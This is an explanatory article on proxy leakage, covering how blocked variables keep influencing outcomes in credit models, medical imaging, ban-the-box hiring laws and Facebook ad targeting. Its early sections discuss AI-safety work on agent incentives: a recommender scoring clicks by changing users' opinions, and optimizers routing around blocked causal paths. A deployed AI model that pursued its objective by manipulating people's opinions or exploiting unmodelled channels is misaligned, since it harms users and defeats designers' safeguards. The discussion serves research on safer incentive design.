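# Proxy leakage: how optimizers work around blocked variables

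## What does it mean to block a variable, and how can its influence survive?

Leakage is influence by or on a variable that continues through another route after a designer tries to cut it off. For example, a bank may not want its credit model to treat applicants differently by race, or a company may not want its recommender system, the software that picks which posts a person sees, to earn clicks by changing that person's opinions. The natural response is to block the variable by deleting it from the inputs, holding it at a hypothetical value while computing the score, or cutting the causal path that runs through it. Researchers in both algorithmic fairness and AI safety have found that blocking a variable often leaves part of its influence in place.

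The process that gets around the block is usually an optimizer, meaning one that selects decisions, models or policies by how well they score on an objective. Training a credit model on past loans is an example, and so, loosely, is a bank manager who keeps whichever lending rule lost the least money last year.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect others. In *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues use a lawn as an example. It rains on 30% of days. The owner runs the sprinkler whenever it is not raining, and the grass turns green if it rains or the sprinkler runs, but not otherwise. The graph has three arrows: rain → sprinkler, rain → grass, and sprinkler → grass.

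A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, such as rain → sprinkler → grass. The route from the sprinkler back to the rain and then on to the grass is not a directed path, because its first step runs against an arrow.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to the value x from outside, so that the usual causes of X no longer determine it. If the water company shuts the valve in the street, that is do(sprinkler = off). On the graph, the intervention removes the arrow from rain into sprinkler and leaves the other two arrows alone. Merely noticing that the sprinkler is off is a different matter, since Mr Jones leaves it off only when it rains. The arithmetic of the lawn shows how far the two come apart:

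| Sprinkler | Chance of rain | Chance of green grass |
|---|---|---|
| Seen to be off | 100% | 100% |
| Seen to be on | 0% | 100% |
| do(off) | 30% | 30% |
| do(on) | 30% | 100% |

The rain column shows correlation without causal influence. The sprinkler perfectly predicts the weather, but turning it on or off doesn't change the weather. The grass column shows the opposite pattern. The grass is green every day, whether the sprinkler is on or off, so a diary of both would show no correlation. But if someone shuts the valve, the grass is green on only 30% of days. The sprinkler has a large causal influence on the grass, which is hidden because Mr Jones adjusts the sprinkler in response to the rain.

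When one variable directly causes another and the two also share a common cause, both routes make them statistically dependent, but only the direct route carries the causal effect (*A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, 2024). *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021) includes a proof that, under the standard assumptions, two correlated variables either have a directed path from one to the other or share a common cause. Intervening on one changes the other only if a directed path leads from the first to the second. Selection can also produce a correlation. For example, if two diseases can each put a person in hospital, they may correlate among hospital patients even though neither causes the other and they share no common cause.

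Records of what happened are not enough to predict the effect of an intervention. Hammond and colleagues point out that the same table of frequencies for a sprinkler and grass is consistent with the sprinkler affecting the grass or the grass affecting the sprinkler. Someone has to determine the direction of causation from an experiment or from knowledge of how sprinklers work, and may get it wrong.

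### The input side and the output side

Blocking a variable on the input side aims to keep a decision from depending on it. For example, a lender's decision should not depend on an applicant's race. Personal traits that a decision is not supposed to depend on are called protected attributes. The simplest block is to delete race from the model's input data, a policy known in the fairness literature as fairness through unawareness.

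*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the list of inputs is a poor guide to what a decision depends on. A university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this invented cohort, race affects which high school a student attends, the high school affects the quality of the education, and the education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these and carries no information about grades, so the most accurate predictor ignores it even though it is an input. Race is not an input, but it still influences the predictions through high school, which the predictor uses because it is informative about grades.

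"Depend" can also mean something weaker. A grandparent's country of birth affects both a person's ethnicity and their surname, so a lending model that uses surnames can track ethnicity even though ethnicity did not cause the surname. This distinction affects the remedy, because a repair that cuts only the causal paths leading out of ethnicity would leave the surname in the model.

On the output side, the aim is to keep an agent from pursuing its goal by influencing a particular variable. Suppose a recommender scores a point for every click. The posts it shows affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can change its utility, the score it is built to maximise, by influencing that variable. A graph allows for such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the agent's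 decision, through the variable, to the utility. The user's opinions meet this condition. Emotional users' clicks may be easier to predict, so the recommender could score higher by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

Rewarding the recommender for encouraging good opinions would require someone to specify which opinions are good. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use the term "delicate state" for a part of the world that, like a user's opinions, is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. They prefer to remove any incentive to control it. For the recommender, Everitt and colleagues suggest scoring the system on the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. This removes the arrow from changed opinions to the score, and with it the instrumental control incentive, but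 the arrow from posts to opinions remains, so posts can still change what the user thinks. A path-specific objective generalizes this approach by counting only the effects of an action that travel along chosen causal paths.

A designer has to worry about different routes on the input side and the output side. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, observe that information can flow in both directions along a causal arrow, while influence flows only forward. Wet ground is evidence of rain, but hosing the ground does not bring rain. So on the input side, almost anything correlated with race could carry information about it, whether it is a cause of race, an effect of it, or neither. On the output side, the designer only has to consider directed paths that lead out of the agent's decision.

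The output side is harder to check than the input side. A lender that holds data on race can look for proxies in its existing records by testing how well the remaining inputs predict race. A company can't tell from its existing records alone whether its posts changed anyone's opinions, because users who see a lot of political posts may have had strong politics to begin with. Finding out takes an experiment or a causal graph that someone is prepared to defend.

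### Three forms of leakage

Leakage through a correlated proxy happens when a variable the designer kept carries information about the blocked one and stands in for it. Suppose a lender deletes race but keeps postcode, in a city where people of different races live in different districts. The model then scores the districts differently and reproduces much of the old racial pattern, as in redlining, the refusal of credit to whole neighbourhoods.

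This form is the best documented. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) treats it as established that leaving out protected attributes is generally not enough to prevent discrimination, because other variables can encode group membership. It is less clear in theory when a system has an incentive to use one observation as a proxy for another variable, which Everitt, Fox and colleagues list as an open problem.

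Leakage through an unmodelled channel happens when the designer's causal graph omits a real route of influence. Suppose the designers of a recommender block the path from posts to opinions to clicks, but the system also chooses which comments appear under each post, and their graph has no arrow from comments to opinions. Comments that enrage people then raise the score through a route that the block does not cover.

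Leaving an arrow out of a causal diagram is a strong assumption. Koen Holtman makes this point in a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual Control Incentives* (2021), a post about a game company whose system picks opponents for its players and profits when they buy items. Holtman argues that drawing the system's influence on purchases as passing only through a player's ranking of the items and knowledge of the game means assuming that no other channel exists. But there is another channel, because the system could pick an opponent who is sure to win and take all of the player's possessions, so the player would have to buy replacements.

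In the last form, an action chosen for permitted reasons changes the blocked variable as a side effect. Suppose every post a recommender can show changes the reader's mind about something. The recommender will then change minds whichever post it picks, even if its score doesn't account for the change.

That example is also Holtman's, and it requires neither a proxy nor a gap in the graph, which includes the arrow from posts to opinions. Everitt and colleagues state explicitly that instrumental control incentives exclude side effects. Even if every optimal policy pushes a variable in the same direction, there is no such incentive if that variable does not affect the utility. Proving that an agent has no incentive to control people's opinions therefore does not prove that it will leave their opinions alone.

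Real cases may fall under more than one heading. Everitt and colleagues note that a predictor may gain access to a sensitive attribute through unanticipated correlations between that attribute and the inputs. Those inputs act as a proxy, and the graph is also incomplete because it omits the correlations.

### Why an optimizer needs no intention to evade

An optimizer can work around a blocked variable without intending to. Suppose a bank lends to two groups of equal size, with default rates of 10% and 20%. Each group has its own district, where 90% of its members live, and the other 10% live in the other group's district. Within each group, the default rate is the same in both districts.

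A model that uses group membership predicts default rates of 10% for one group and 20% for the other. Once group membership is deleted, the most accurate predictions from district alone are 11% in one district and 19% in the other. The average predicted risk is then 11.8% for the first group and 18.2% for the second. The gap between the groups falls from 10 percentage points to 6.4, so almost two thirds of it remains.

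A rule that distinguishes the districts makes smaller errors than one that predicts 15% for everybody, so training keeps it, even though reconstructing anyone's group was not part of the objective. Deleting the variable removed an input but did not change that objective. Selection on accuracy will favour using another input as long as the blocked variable helps to predict the outcome and that input carries some of the same information that the remaining inputs don't already supply.

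The same logic holds when the optimizer selects actions. If enraging comments raise clicks, policies that happen to promote them score better, and training keeps those policies whether or not anything inside the system represents "opinions" or "manipulation". Analysts can therefore reason about incentives without examining the system's internals. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) assumes only that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals, and describes the resulting predictions as imperfect.

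Side effects fit this account less well because they need not raise the score, so selection may neither favor nor disfavor them. They become systematic when the actions that score well for legitimate reasons also move the blocked variable.

Leakage may get worse as optimizers get stronger, in at least three ways. Harder selection puts more weight on small gains in the score, a more flexible model can combine many faint proxies into a good one, and a wider range of actions includes more routes that nobody mapped. But a stronger optimizer may also have less reason to use a proxy. If a lender's model can measure an applicant's ability to repay directly and well, race adds little to its predictions, so a proxy for race is hardly worth using.

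A causal graph is not enough to decide between these. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria depend only on which arrows exist, so the criteria can rule an incentive in or out but cannot compare the strengths of different incentives. Measurement is needed to find how much influence leaks and how that amount changes with the optimizer.

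## Why does deleting a protected attribute leave its influence in the decision?

### Redlining

The best-known proxy in American lending is the neighbourhood. Redlining shut out even people who personally qualified for a loan. According to Federal Reserve History's *Redlining*, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency that insured mortgages, practised it from its first year, 1934. Its staff considered a loan unsound if the house stood in a neighbourhood where Black people lived or might come to live, because the house could lose value before the borrower repaid the loan. Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, found that the FHA did not insure mortgages in the poor urban neighbourhoods where the vast majority of urban Black Americans lived. This pattern predated the infamous maps drawn by another agency,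 the Home Owners' Loan Corporation.

The Federal Housing Administration's 1938 manual named race openly, and neighbourhood became a disguise for it later. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, write that state and federal laws of the mid-twentieth century barred banks and insurers from considering race, and that many of them responded by refusing to serve mostly Black areas. Such a lender could truthfully say that it never looked at an applicant's race. It would also turn away white applicants who lived in those areas, and could accept Black applicants who lived elsewhere. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 outlawed racially motivated redlining as well.

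Those lenders knew what they could infer from an address and used it on purpose. A prediction model can produce a similar result even when nobody involved has thought about the connection.

### How the remaining variable takes over

Suppose an employer wants to predict how soon job applicants will retire. Call the retirement score Y, the applicant's age A, and the years of work experience X. All three are on a standard scale, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. On that scale, the correlation between two variables is also the slope of the best straight-line prediction of one from the other. Let the correlation between age and experience be 0.6, and let

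Y = 0.5A + 0.3X + noise,

where the noise has nothing to do with either variable.

A model that has both inputs learns a weight of 0.5 for age and 0.3 for experience. Applicants who are one unit older have 0.6 units more experience on average. The model's predictions for them are therefore higher on average by 0.5 for age itself and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the additional experience, or 0.68 in total.

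US law bars employers from considering age in hiring, so the employer deletes age from the data and retrains the model with experience as the only input. Applicants with one more unit of experience score 0.3 higher on Y because of the experience. They are also 0.6 units older on average, which adds another 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The most accurate weight on experience is therefore 0.6, twice what it was before. Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias.

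Among the same applicants, one unit of age still comes with 0.6 units of experience. The model multiplies that by 0.6, so the slope of the predictions on age is 0.36, down from 0.68 before age was deleted. Half of the remaining slope, 0.18, is experience's own effect. The other half is the effect of age, which reaches the predictions through the inflated weight on experience.

The inflated weight makes the model more accurate. With a weight of 0.6 on experience, the model explains 36% of the variation in Y, and with the original 0.3 it would explain only 27%. A designer can correct the weight only by accepting larger errors.

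In general, if A has weight a, X has weight b and their correlation is r, the slope of the prediction on A is a + br with both inputs and ar² + br after A is deleted. Deletion multiplies the first term by r² and leaves the second unchanged. At a correlation of 0.6, 36% of the attribute's own contribution remains, and at 0.9, 81% remains. In the lending example with two districts, group and district had a correlation of 0.8, so 64% of the gap in predicted risk remained.

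Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that if the outcome is associated with a protected characteristic, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the association. The employer could remove it only by using inputs unrelated to age, which would probably predict retirement poorly.

### Many weak proxies

Deleting experience too, along with anything else that tracks age closely, may not solve this, because weak clues add up. Leakage depends on how much the remaining inputs reveal about age together.

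Suppose a population has two groups of equal size, and we have a set of clues that each indicate a person's group correctly 60% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Suppose also that the clues' errors are independent within each group. The simplest way to combine the clues is a majority vote. With 25 clues, an average of 15 are right, and the vote fails only if fewer than 13 are. With 101 clues, an average of about 61 are right, and the vote fails only if fewer than 51 are, which is rare. The last column applies the r² rule to the result of the vote.

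| Number of clues | Vote finds the true group | Share of the attribute's own contribution that survives deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 4% |
| 25 | 85% | 48% |
| 101 | 98% | 92% |

An auditor who checked these 101 columns one at a time would find nothing alarming in any of them. Weerts and colleagues warn that practitioners may not know that features are linked to protected characteristics, especially if the link appears only when the features are combined.

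The table's result depends heavily on the assumption that the clues are independent. Twenty-five copies of the same clue are no better than one, and real clues overlap. A family that lives in a district where most people belong to another group probably also uses that district's school and shops, so all three clues suggest the wrong group for that family. Adding real proxies therefore improves accuracy more slowly than the table suggests. But a trained model isn't limited to a simple vote. It can give more weight to the better clues, and a flexible model for mortgage lending can also use combinations, such as a certain income together with a certain loan size.

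### When is a proxy discrimination?

Law professors Prince and Schwarcz argue that this mechanism threatens some anti-discrimination laws. A predictive model is trained to find correlations between its inputs and a target, whereas a traditional statistical model starts from a person's idea of what causes what. If the law forbids the use of a trait that predicts the target, and no permitted data capture the same information more directly, training will favour permitted inputs that correlate with the trait. Prince and Schwarcz consider this "virtually inevitable". They think banning the obvious proxies does little, because the next model will rely on less obvious ones, and they expect the problem to grow as models improve and datasets get bigger.

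The argument depends on what the permitted data can measure. Prince and Schwarcz think the risk is greatest when the forbidden trait causes the outcome, as when a genetic mutation causes disease. They think it is also substantial when the trait predicts the outcome for reasons nobody can yet measure. But if the trait is useful only as a rough guide to something measurable, such as whether a person finished college, they expect better data to reduce the temptation to rely on the trait, because a firm can use the college record instead.

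They define proxy discrimination as a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, which lawyers call disparate impact, and that is useful to the firm at least partly because of that impact. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to BRCA testing. The test looks for gene variants that strongly predict certain cancers, and members are more likely to have these variants in their family. The model charges them more for that reason, so the insurer is discriminating by proxy on genetic information, even if it asked only for a good prediction of claims.

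The same surcharge falls mostly on Black customers. Prince and Schwarcz nonetheless say that the insurer is probably not discriminating by proxy on race, because race isn't what makes membership in the Facebook group predictive. They call this correlation "fortuitous" and complain that most writing on the subject doesn't distinguish the two cases. They test for proxy discrimination by imagining that the trait in question is added to the model. If each customer's genetic risk were added, group membership would probably stop predicting claims, whereas if race were added, membership would predict them as well as before, provided that things like income and access to health care explain any racial difference in life expectancy.

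That proviso matters, as an example from Weerts and colleagues shows. A hiring model scores applicants by the vocabulary in their letters. They assume that education improves vocabulary and also makes people less religious, so the model gives religious applicants lower scores although religion has no effect on how qualified they are. Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, this is an accidental correlation. But if the employer added religion to the model, the weight on vocabulary would still fall a little, because religion is itself a clue to education. Showing that a variable is a proxy therefore requires defending a causal graph, not just observing a drop in the variable's weight.

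Many variables will be partly proxies and partly informative in their own right. In the retirement example, adding age back to the model halves the weight on experience, so experience was both. The definition would still cover it because it includes the words "at least in part".

The religious applicant loses the job either way, but the distinction matters for legal and practical reasons. In EU law, an employer can defend indirect discrimination by showing that the practice is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate goal, while direct discrimination has almost no defence. Weerts and colleagues argue that a model can discriminate directly if it relies on something inextricably linked to a protected trait, as the EU's Court of Justice held that pregnancy is linked to sex. The practical reason is that better data on genetic risk would make the Facebook group useless to the insurer, but better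 data on race would not.

### Race in medical images

The proxies so far have been columns in a table, which someone could inspect. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, studied medical scans, which have no column to delete. They trained standard image-recognition networks to predict patients' self-reported race from the scans, a task that radiologists generally believe is impossible.

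Most of the data came from three collections of chest X-rays, covering about 209,000 patients. The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient from a racial group than to a random patient from outside it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. The AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 on new patients from the collection that the model had trained on, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on a different collection. The models also predicted race from chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81).

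The team then tested whether age, sex, disease or body build could explain the networks' performance. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. The networks performed about as well on patients whose X-rays showed no disease as they did overall.

The researchers also damaged the images to find out where the information was. At a resolution of 160 × 160 pixels the AUC was still above 0.95, and even 4 × 4 pixels gave better results than chance. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. In most cases the networks did almost as well with one ninth of the picture as with the whole. They also continued to do well after a high-pass filter removed broad shapes and shading and kept fine texture, although the radiologists on the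 team could not recognise the filtered images as X-rays.

Gichoya and colleagues concluded that it may be impossible to make a medical model "colorblind" by removing the features that carry information about race. Their results support the claim that this information is spread out and hard to isolate. They are weaker evidence of where it comes from, because the study ruled out only a handful of possible explanations.

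Later researchers have found some of the other sources of the signal. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether it lies in the shades of grey rather than the anatomy. According to Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Burns's team could identify race from only a count of the pixels in each shade. Sutariya and Petersen also cite William Lotter (2024), who found that technical settings, such as whether the X-ray beam enters from the front or the back, contribute a good deal. His finding casts doubt on Gichoya and colleagues' assumption that, in two of their collections, the hospitals took images the same way whatever the patient's race.

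Shades of grey can't fully explain how the networks predicted race, though, because they still did so after a high-pass filter removed the overall brightness. The cues also differ between types of scan. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, a study of heart MRI, the networks responded most to fat under the skin and image artefacts, and still predicted race accurately after the researchers removed the heart from the picture. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound, race prediction was weaker, did not carry over well between hospitals, and seemed to rely on known differences between the patient groups. There may be no single cause. Many small differences in bodies, equipment and procedure would together behave much like the 101 clues.

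### Do diagnostic models use the signal?

A network's ability to predict race shows only that its inputs contain information about race. Weerts and colleagues distinguish whether a variable can serve as a proxy from whether a model uses it as one, and the medical debate has largely been about whether models do.

In *Reading Race* (2021), an earlier version of the X-ray study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues trained a network to detect disease, then froze everything except its last layer and trained a new last layer to predict race. The resulting model predicted race with an AUC of 0.86. The published paper goes further and states that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups.

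Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, objected that training a new last layer to predict race can't show that the original model used race to detect disease. For example, a model might describe each object by two numbers and combine them to tell blue objects from orange ones. Another model might weight the same two numbers differently to tell circles from crosses, even though shape plays no part in the first model's decision about colour. In the same way, a new last layer can predict race from features that the old last layer used only to detect disease.

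There is evidence that networks trained for other tasks can still encode race. Sutariya and Petersen report that Glocker's group found that single-disease models encoded race about as well as a network trained on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs. In *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, a network built to predict race from mammograms reached an AUC of 0.95, while predicting race from the features of networks built to measure breast density gave AUCs of 0.79 to 0.83. Racial variation in a density network's training data made no substantial difference. After limiting their data to frontal views and one image per patient, Sutariya and Petersen found that their own diagnostic models encoded race only faintly, with an AUC of 0.64.

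A better way to find out whether a model uses race is to change how strongly it encodes race and see whether its diagnoses change. Brown and colleagues (2023) did this in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* with models that detect an enlarged heart. They trained 125 versions with a setting that strengthened or weakened the encoding of race. Versions that encoded race more strongly tended to have larger differences in error rates between Black and white patients (correlation 0.47). Some of the fairer versions diagnosed just as accurately, so accuracy did not depend on the racial signal in this case. MIT News (2024) reports a similar pattern from a comparison of models in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, where the models that predicted demographics most accurately also had the largest fairness gaps. This is weaker evidence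 because the models may have differed in other ways too.

Unequal error rates alone don't show that a protected attribute influences a model's decisions. In one of the collections that Glocker and colleagues used, 38% of the X-rays from Black patients showed no disease, compared with 29% from white patients, and the Black patients were also younger. When the researchers resampled the test data to even out such differences, the gap in error rates narrowed.

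The largest comparison gave similar results. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals, each a simple classifier on top of a fixed image-processing network. None of the models was significantly worse at ranking sick patients above healthy ones in any racial group. But each model used one cut-off score for everybody, and at that cut-off the false alarm rate differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The typical gaps were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 healthy images. A model that treated race as a sign of disease would produce such a gap by shifting one group's scores, but a real difference in age or illness between the groups could do the same. The pattern also appeared when the researchers used an image-processing network with random weights, so the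 gap did not require a network that had learned anything about race or disease.

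## What happened when laws and platforms withheld a variable from real decision-makers?

When a law or legal settlement takes away a variable that decision-makers already use, researchers can compare their decisions before and after. The most evidence comes from American job applications. Many forms ask applicants to tick a box if they have a criminal conviction, and "ban-the-box" laws forbid employers to ask this at that stage. A 2021 count found such laws in 37 states and 150 cities and counties (Kaestner and Wang, 2024, *Ban-the-Box Laws*).

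Employers may still check records later. New Jersey allows this after the first interview, and New York City only after a conditional job offer. Supporters hoped that employers would find it harder to reject an applicant over an old conviction once they had met him. They also expected the laws to narrow the racial gap in employment, because black men are more likely than white men to have a record. But employers who want to avoid people with records and can't ask at the start may go by other clues, including race.

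### Callbacks before and after the ban

Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online applications from invented young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after bans took effect there in 2015. Most of the employers were chain shops and restaurants. The applicants came in pairs, one with a distinctly black name and one with a distinctly white name. The researchers randomly assigned whether each applicant had a felony conviction, whether he had a one-year gap between jobs, and whether he had a high school diploma or a GED (a certificate for people who did not finish high school). Each applicant with a record had a single minor conviction for a nonviolent drug or property crime, more than two years old, and had served no time in jail or prison.

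The employers that matter most are those that had asked about convictions and had to stop. Agan (2018), in *Criminal Records as a Barrier to Employment*, gives the share of applications to these employers that led to a callback:

| Applicant | Before the ban, with a record | Before the ban, no record | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.0% | 13.4% | 10.3% |
| White | 8.7% | 14.1% | 14.8% |

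Before the ban, white applicants had a callback advantage of 0.8 percentage points (7%), which is small enough to be chance. The advantage grew to 4.4 points (43%) after the ban, according to J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary of the experiment. White men with records gained the most. After the ban, employers called white applicants about as often as they had previously called white men with clean records. The callback rate fell about three points for black men with clean records and rose about two points for black men with convictions.

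A change in the season or the local economy could also move callback rates, so Agan and Starr compared these employers with others that had never asked about convictions. They measured how much the racial gap grew at the first group and subtracted any growth at the second. In an earlier draft, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), they estimated the resulting increase at about four points. Roughly half came from fewer callbacks for black applicants and half from more callbacks for white applicants. The increase was similar in both places, although the applications sent before the ban went out in winter in New Jersey and in summer in New York. Something other than the ban could explain the increase only if, within a few months, it had changed the racial gap at employers that had used the box but not at the others.

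Agan and Starr favor the explanation that employers guessed at criminal records from race, but they also consider another. Some employers may reject a borderline applicant if he is black or has a record. Under a ban, they would still reject borderline black applicants, but would no longer reject borderline white men for having records. The racial gap would then widen even if no one guessed that a particular black man had a conviction.

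The draft says both explanations probably contributed and that the sample was too small to separate them. But the table suggests that the second can explain only a small part of the change. Among men with clean records, employers of that kind would have favoured white applicants over black applicants even before the ban, but the gap then was only 0.7 points.

The effect on black men as a group depends on how many of them have records. Half of the invented applicants had records, so the gains and losses among black applicants nearly cancelled out. By the draft's estimates, 29% of real young black men without a college degree had a conviction, as did 25% of their white counterparts. With those shares, the callback rates in the table imply that callbacks would fall from 11.8% to 10.3% for black men and rise from 12.8% to 14.8% for white men. Black men would gain on average only if more than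 57% of them had records.

That arithmetic applies only to employers that used to ask. Rose (2021) points out in *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?* that they made up just 37% of the stores in the experiment. Across all the stores, callback rates rose slightly after the bans for both black and white applicants. The applicants were also fictitious and couldn't attend interviews, so the experiment could not show who would have got the job.

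### Did employment change?

Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, compared actual employment in places that adopted bans at different times. They used data from 2004 to 2014 from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government household survey. After a ban, employment among black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree fell by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%. Employment among Hispanic men of the same age and education fell by 2.3 points, though the statistical support for this result was weaker.

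Several details fit the idea that employers were guessing. The effect was larger for men who had not finished high school, who are more likely to have been in prison recently. It was smaller where black people made up more of the population, perhaps because employers there could not fill jobs without hiring black applicants. Older black men without degrees, who are less likely to have a recent conviction, became more likely to have a job.

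However, the survey doesn't record who has a conviction, so the 3.4 points combine any harm to men without criminal records and any benefit to men who have them. The estimate also depends on the assumption that, without the bans, employment in the places that adopted them would have followed the same trend as employment elsewhere.

Later work has weakened the finding. Kaestner and Wang used the same survey and a similar method but extended the period to 2019, by which time many more laws covered private employers. They reproduced a fall of three to four points for young black men up to 2014. But they found a rise of two to three points from 2014 to 2019 and a fall of about two points over the whole period, neither of which was statistically significant.

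Kaestner and Wang also found that the fall in black men's employment before 2014 came mainly from laws that covered only state government jobs. These laws were associated with a drop of about ten percentage points, although only about 2% of the men in the sample worked for a state. In places with many state workers, where such a law should matter most, the effect was close to zero. They conclude that the original result was probably spurious, though they can't rule out that employers discriminated more in the earlier period because jobs were scarcer.

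Their own null result for the whole period does not rule out an effect as large as Doleac and Hansen's. The standard error implies a 95% range from a fall of about 4.6 points to a rise of about half a point. For 2014 to 2019 alone, the range runs from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 6.4, which does rule out an effect that large.

Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in how Doleac and Hansen had recorded the laws. The estimate from the Current Population Survey barely changed. But they could no longer find an effect in the American Community Survey, whose much larger sample should have revealed a real effect of that size. The difference between the two surveys' estimates was statistically significant, and they found no explanation for it in the make-up of the samples or the survey weights.

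Other researchers have followed people known to have criminal records. Rose studied a 2013 Seattle law that covered both private and public employers, using earnings and court data on roughly 300,000 people with records in Washington State. He used three methods to compare people in and around Seattle with people elsewhere, and found that the law had almost no effect on their employment or earnings. Among people leaving prison, he could have detected a change in employment of less than one percentage point.

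Results from other places differ. In Massachusetts, Jackson and Zhao found that a similar reform lowered the employment of people with records by 2.4 percentage points, which they attributed to people holding out for better jobs. Kaestner and Wang doubt this result because employment in the two groups it compared was already diverging before the reform. Craigie found that bans raised the chance of having a public sector job by about four percentage points among young adults with a conviction, without reducing other employment. Shoag and Veuger reported that employment rose by 3.5% in high-crime neighbourhoods. Kaestner and Wang consider that figure implausibly large because only a small fraction of residents there have records.

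These findings can be compatible with a large change in callbacks, because an employer determined not to hire people with records can still reject them after the background check. *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?* (Weiss, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of people with records who passed the final check did not change after two such policies. The paper also raises the possibility that employers who lose access to criminal histories rely more on other criteria that correlate with having a record.

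Many people with criminal records may never have applied to the employers that asked about them. Rose found that after a first conviction, people moved from retail and health care into food service, where employers are less likely to ask. He also cites a survey in which 59% of firms said they rejected at most 5% of applications because of a conviction. If so, a ban changes the outcome of relatively few real applications.

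Most early bans also covered only public employers. In 2013, laws that applied to private employers covered 3% of the young men without degrees in Kaestner and Wang's sample, rising to 26% by 2019. An employment study that ends in 2014 therefore mostly measures the effects of public-employer bans, while Agan and Starr's experiment tested bans that applied to private employers.

The experiment is good evidence that some employers treated black and white applicants more differently once they could no longer see criminal records. The evidence that this lowered black men's employment nationwide is much weaker.

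### Facebook's audiences without age or gender

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool lets an advertiser upload a list of people, such as its current customers, and shows the ad to other users who resemble them. In 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook over discrimination in housing ads. Under the settlement, Facebook built a second version, Special Ad Audiences, for ads about housing, credit and jobs. It works the same way but ignores users' age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, zip code and whom they are "interested in".

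Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared the two tools. They made lists of 10,000 people from public voter records, so they knew each list's make-up, and gave each list to both tools. Then they ran the same ad to both audiences and used Facebook's reports to find the age and gender of the people who saw it.

When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the ad through Lookalike Audiences and 91.2% of those who saw it through Special Ad Audiences. When the list contained only men, the audiences were over 99% and over 95% male, respectively. Switching from an all-male list to an all-female one therefore raised the share of women by more than 95 percentage points with Lookalike Audiences and by more than 86 with Special Ad Audiences. About nine tenths of the effect of the list's gender remained after Facebook removed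 gender and the other profile fields.

The results for age were similar. A list of people aged 18 to 24 produced an audience with an average age of about 22 with either tool. With lists of people over 65, the new tool's audience was slightly closer in age to the typical Facebook user, but still much older.

Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers measured it indirectly. They uploaded large lists of black and white voters in North Carolina and used Facebook's estimates of audience size to work out what share of each list was in the new audience:

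| Original list | Tool | Share of black voters included | Share of white voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In this run, the new tool's audiences were at least as skewed as the old tool's. When Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the test with 20 separate lists for each race, the new tool's audiences were slightly less skewed than the old tool's, but the skew remained. They call the racial results suggestive because the method covers only people in the voter lists, and most of each audience was not in them. Under both tools, the skew by political party was weaker than the skew by race.

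They also tried Special Ad Audiences as an employer might, starting from a list of Facebook's own staff. Of the people who saw the resulting job ad, 88% were men, compared with 54% when the list was random. Almost half of those who saw the ad based on the staff list were men aged 25 to 34. An employer who chose the tool to avoid discriminating could easily end up advertising to people who resemble its current workforce.

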